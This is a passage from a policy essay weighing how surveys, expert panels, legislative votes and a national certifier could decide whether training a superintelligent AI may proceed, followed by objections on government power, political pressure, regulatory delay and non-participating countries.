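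A survey is the most obvious way to look for a consensus. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperformed humans at every task. An organiser could set a pass mark in advance, such as requiring 90% of a defined group to put the chance of catastrophe below 1%.

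The result of a survey might depend on who is asked. Developers' employees know the models best but have a financial interest in continuing, while people who chose to work on AI safety are probably more worried than average. A survey would also count a shared mistake as many separate judgements. An independent panel that published its evidence, reasoning and dissents, somewhat as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, would be better. The panel would need to judge a particular system and method, because general optimism about alignment is little evidence about the model somebody wants to train.

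Public support is easier to measure, but polls and votes are easy to misread. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly. These figures show strong support for restraint, but not what would persuade people to let superintelligence go ahead. Similarly, Landes notes that the voters who passed roughly 33 local measures restricting data centres in the November elections were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and infrastructure.

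A vote in each participating country's legislature would be more workable than polling and would at least make someone accountable for the decision. People could still support a misaligned system, or reject an aligned one because they disliked its effect on their jobs. Public support is therefore a reason to consider a decision legitimate, but it doesn't show that a system is aligned. For ordinary capability advances, a legislature could approve the standard once and leave the certifier to apply it.

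### Objections and replies

Public certification would give governments much power over who may build advanced AI. The MIRI agreement would also require tracking chips and researchers, and Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse this. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. Lehane argues that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, since the leading laboratories now largely write their own rules.

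Both replies are good reasons not to leave the decision to companies, but they do not show that governments would use that power only for safety. Anthropic received no detailed written explanation for the order against it in June. An official with similar discretion over training could punish a critic or favour a friendly company. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, transparency and control shared among several countries. A national certifier should also have to publish its reasons and defend them in court. It should be separate from military and intelligence agencies, which might otherwise approve a model in return for access to it.

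Political pressure can push a certifier towards either approval or refusal. A draft of the June executive order gave the government 90 days to review models, and the signed version allowed 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports an adviser's account that the president had delayed signing the stricter version after objections from industry. But in one exit poll, cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, so officials may come to see refusal as popular. Fixed terms of office and criteria published before training would make interference more visible, though a legislature could still change the law or cut the certifier's budget.

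Governments are also slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately. Developers can carry on while a regulator catches up under today's laws, but the verification rule would make them wait. A slow regulator would therefore cause false stops and long delays, but would not by itself let an unverified model through. An agency could shorten the wait by placing evaluators inside companies before training finished, as the SAFE draft proposes. It would have legal authority and independence from the developer, but would still have to recruit skilled evaluators and give them enough access.

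Countries outside the system are the hardest problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up within a couple of years. They propose offering other states security and access to AI infrastructure if they join, denying chips to those that refuse, and escalating from diplomacy to sanctions and, if necessary, other means of disrupting a dangerous project.

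This is plausible while frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, but controlling those chips is already difficult. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad, which the Commerce Department addressed only in November. Chip restrictions will also become less effective each year if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues therefore want an agreement soon, but they accept that the political will does not exist and propose beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Rival governments could start by showing each other how they test models for misalignment.
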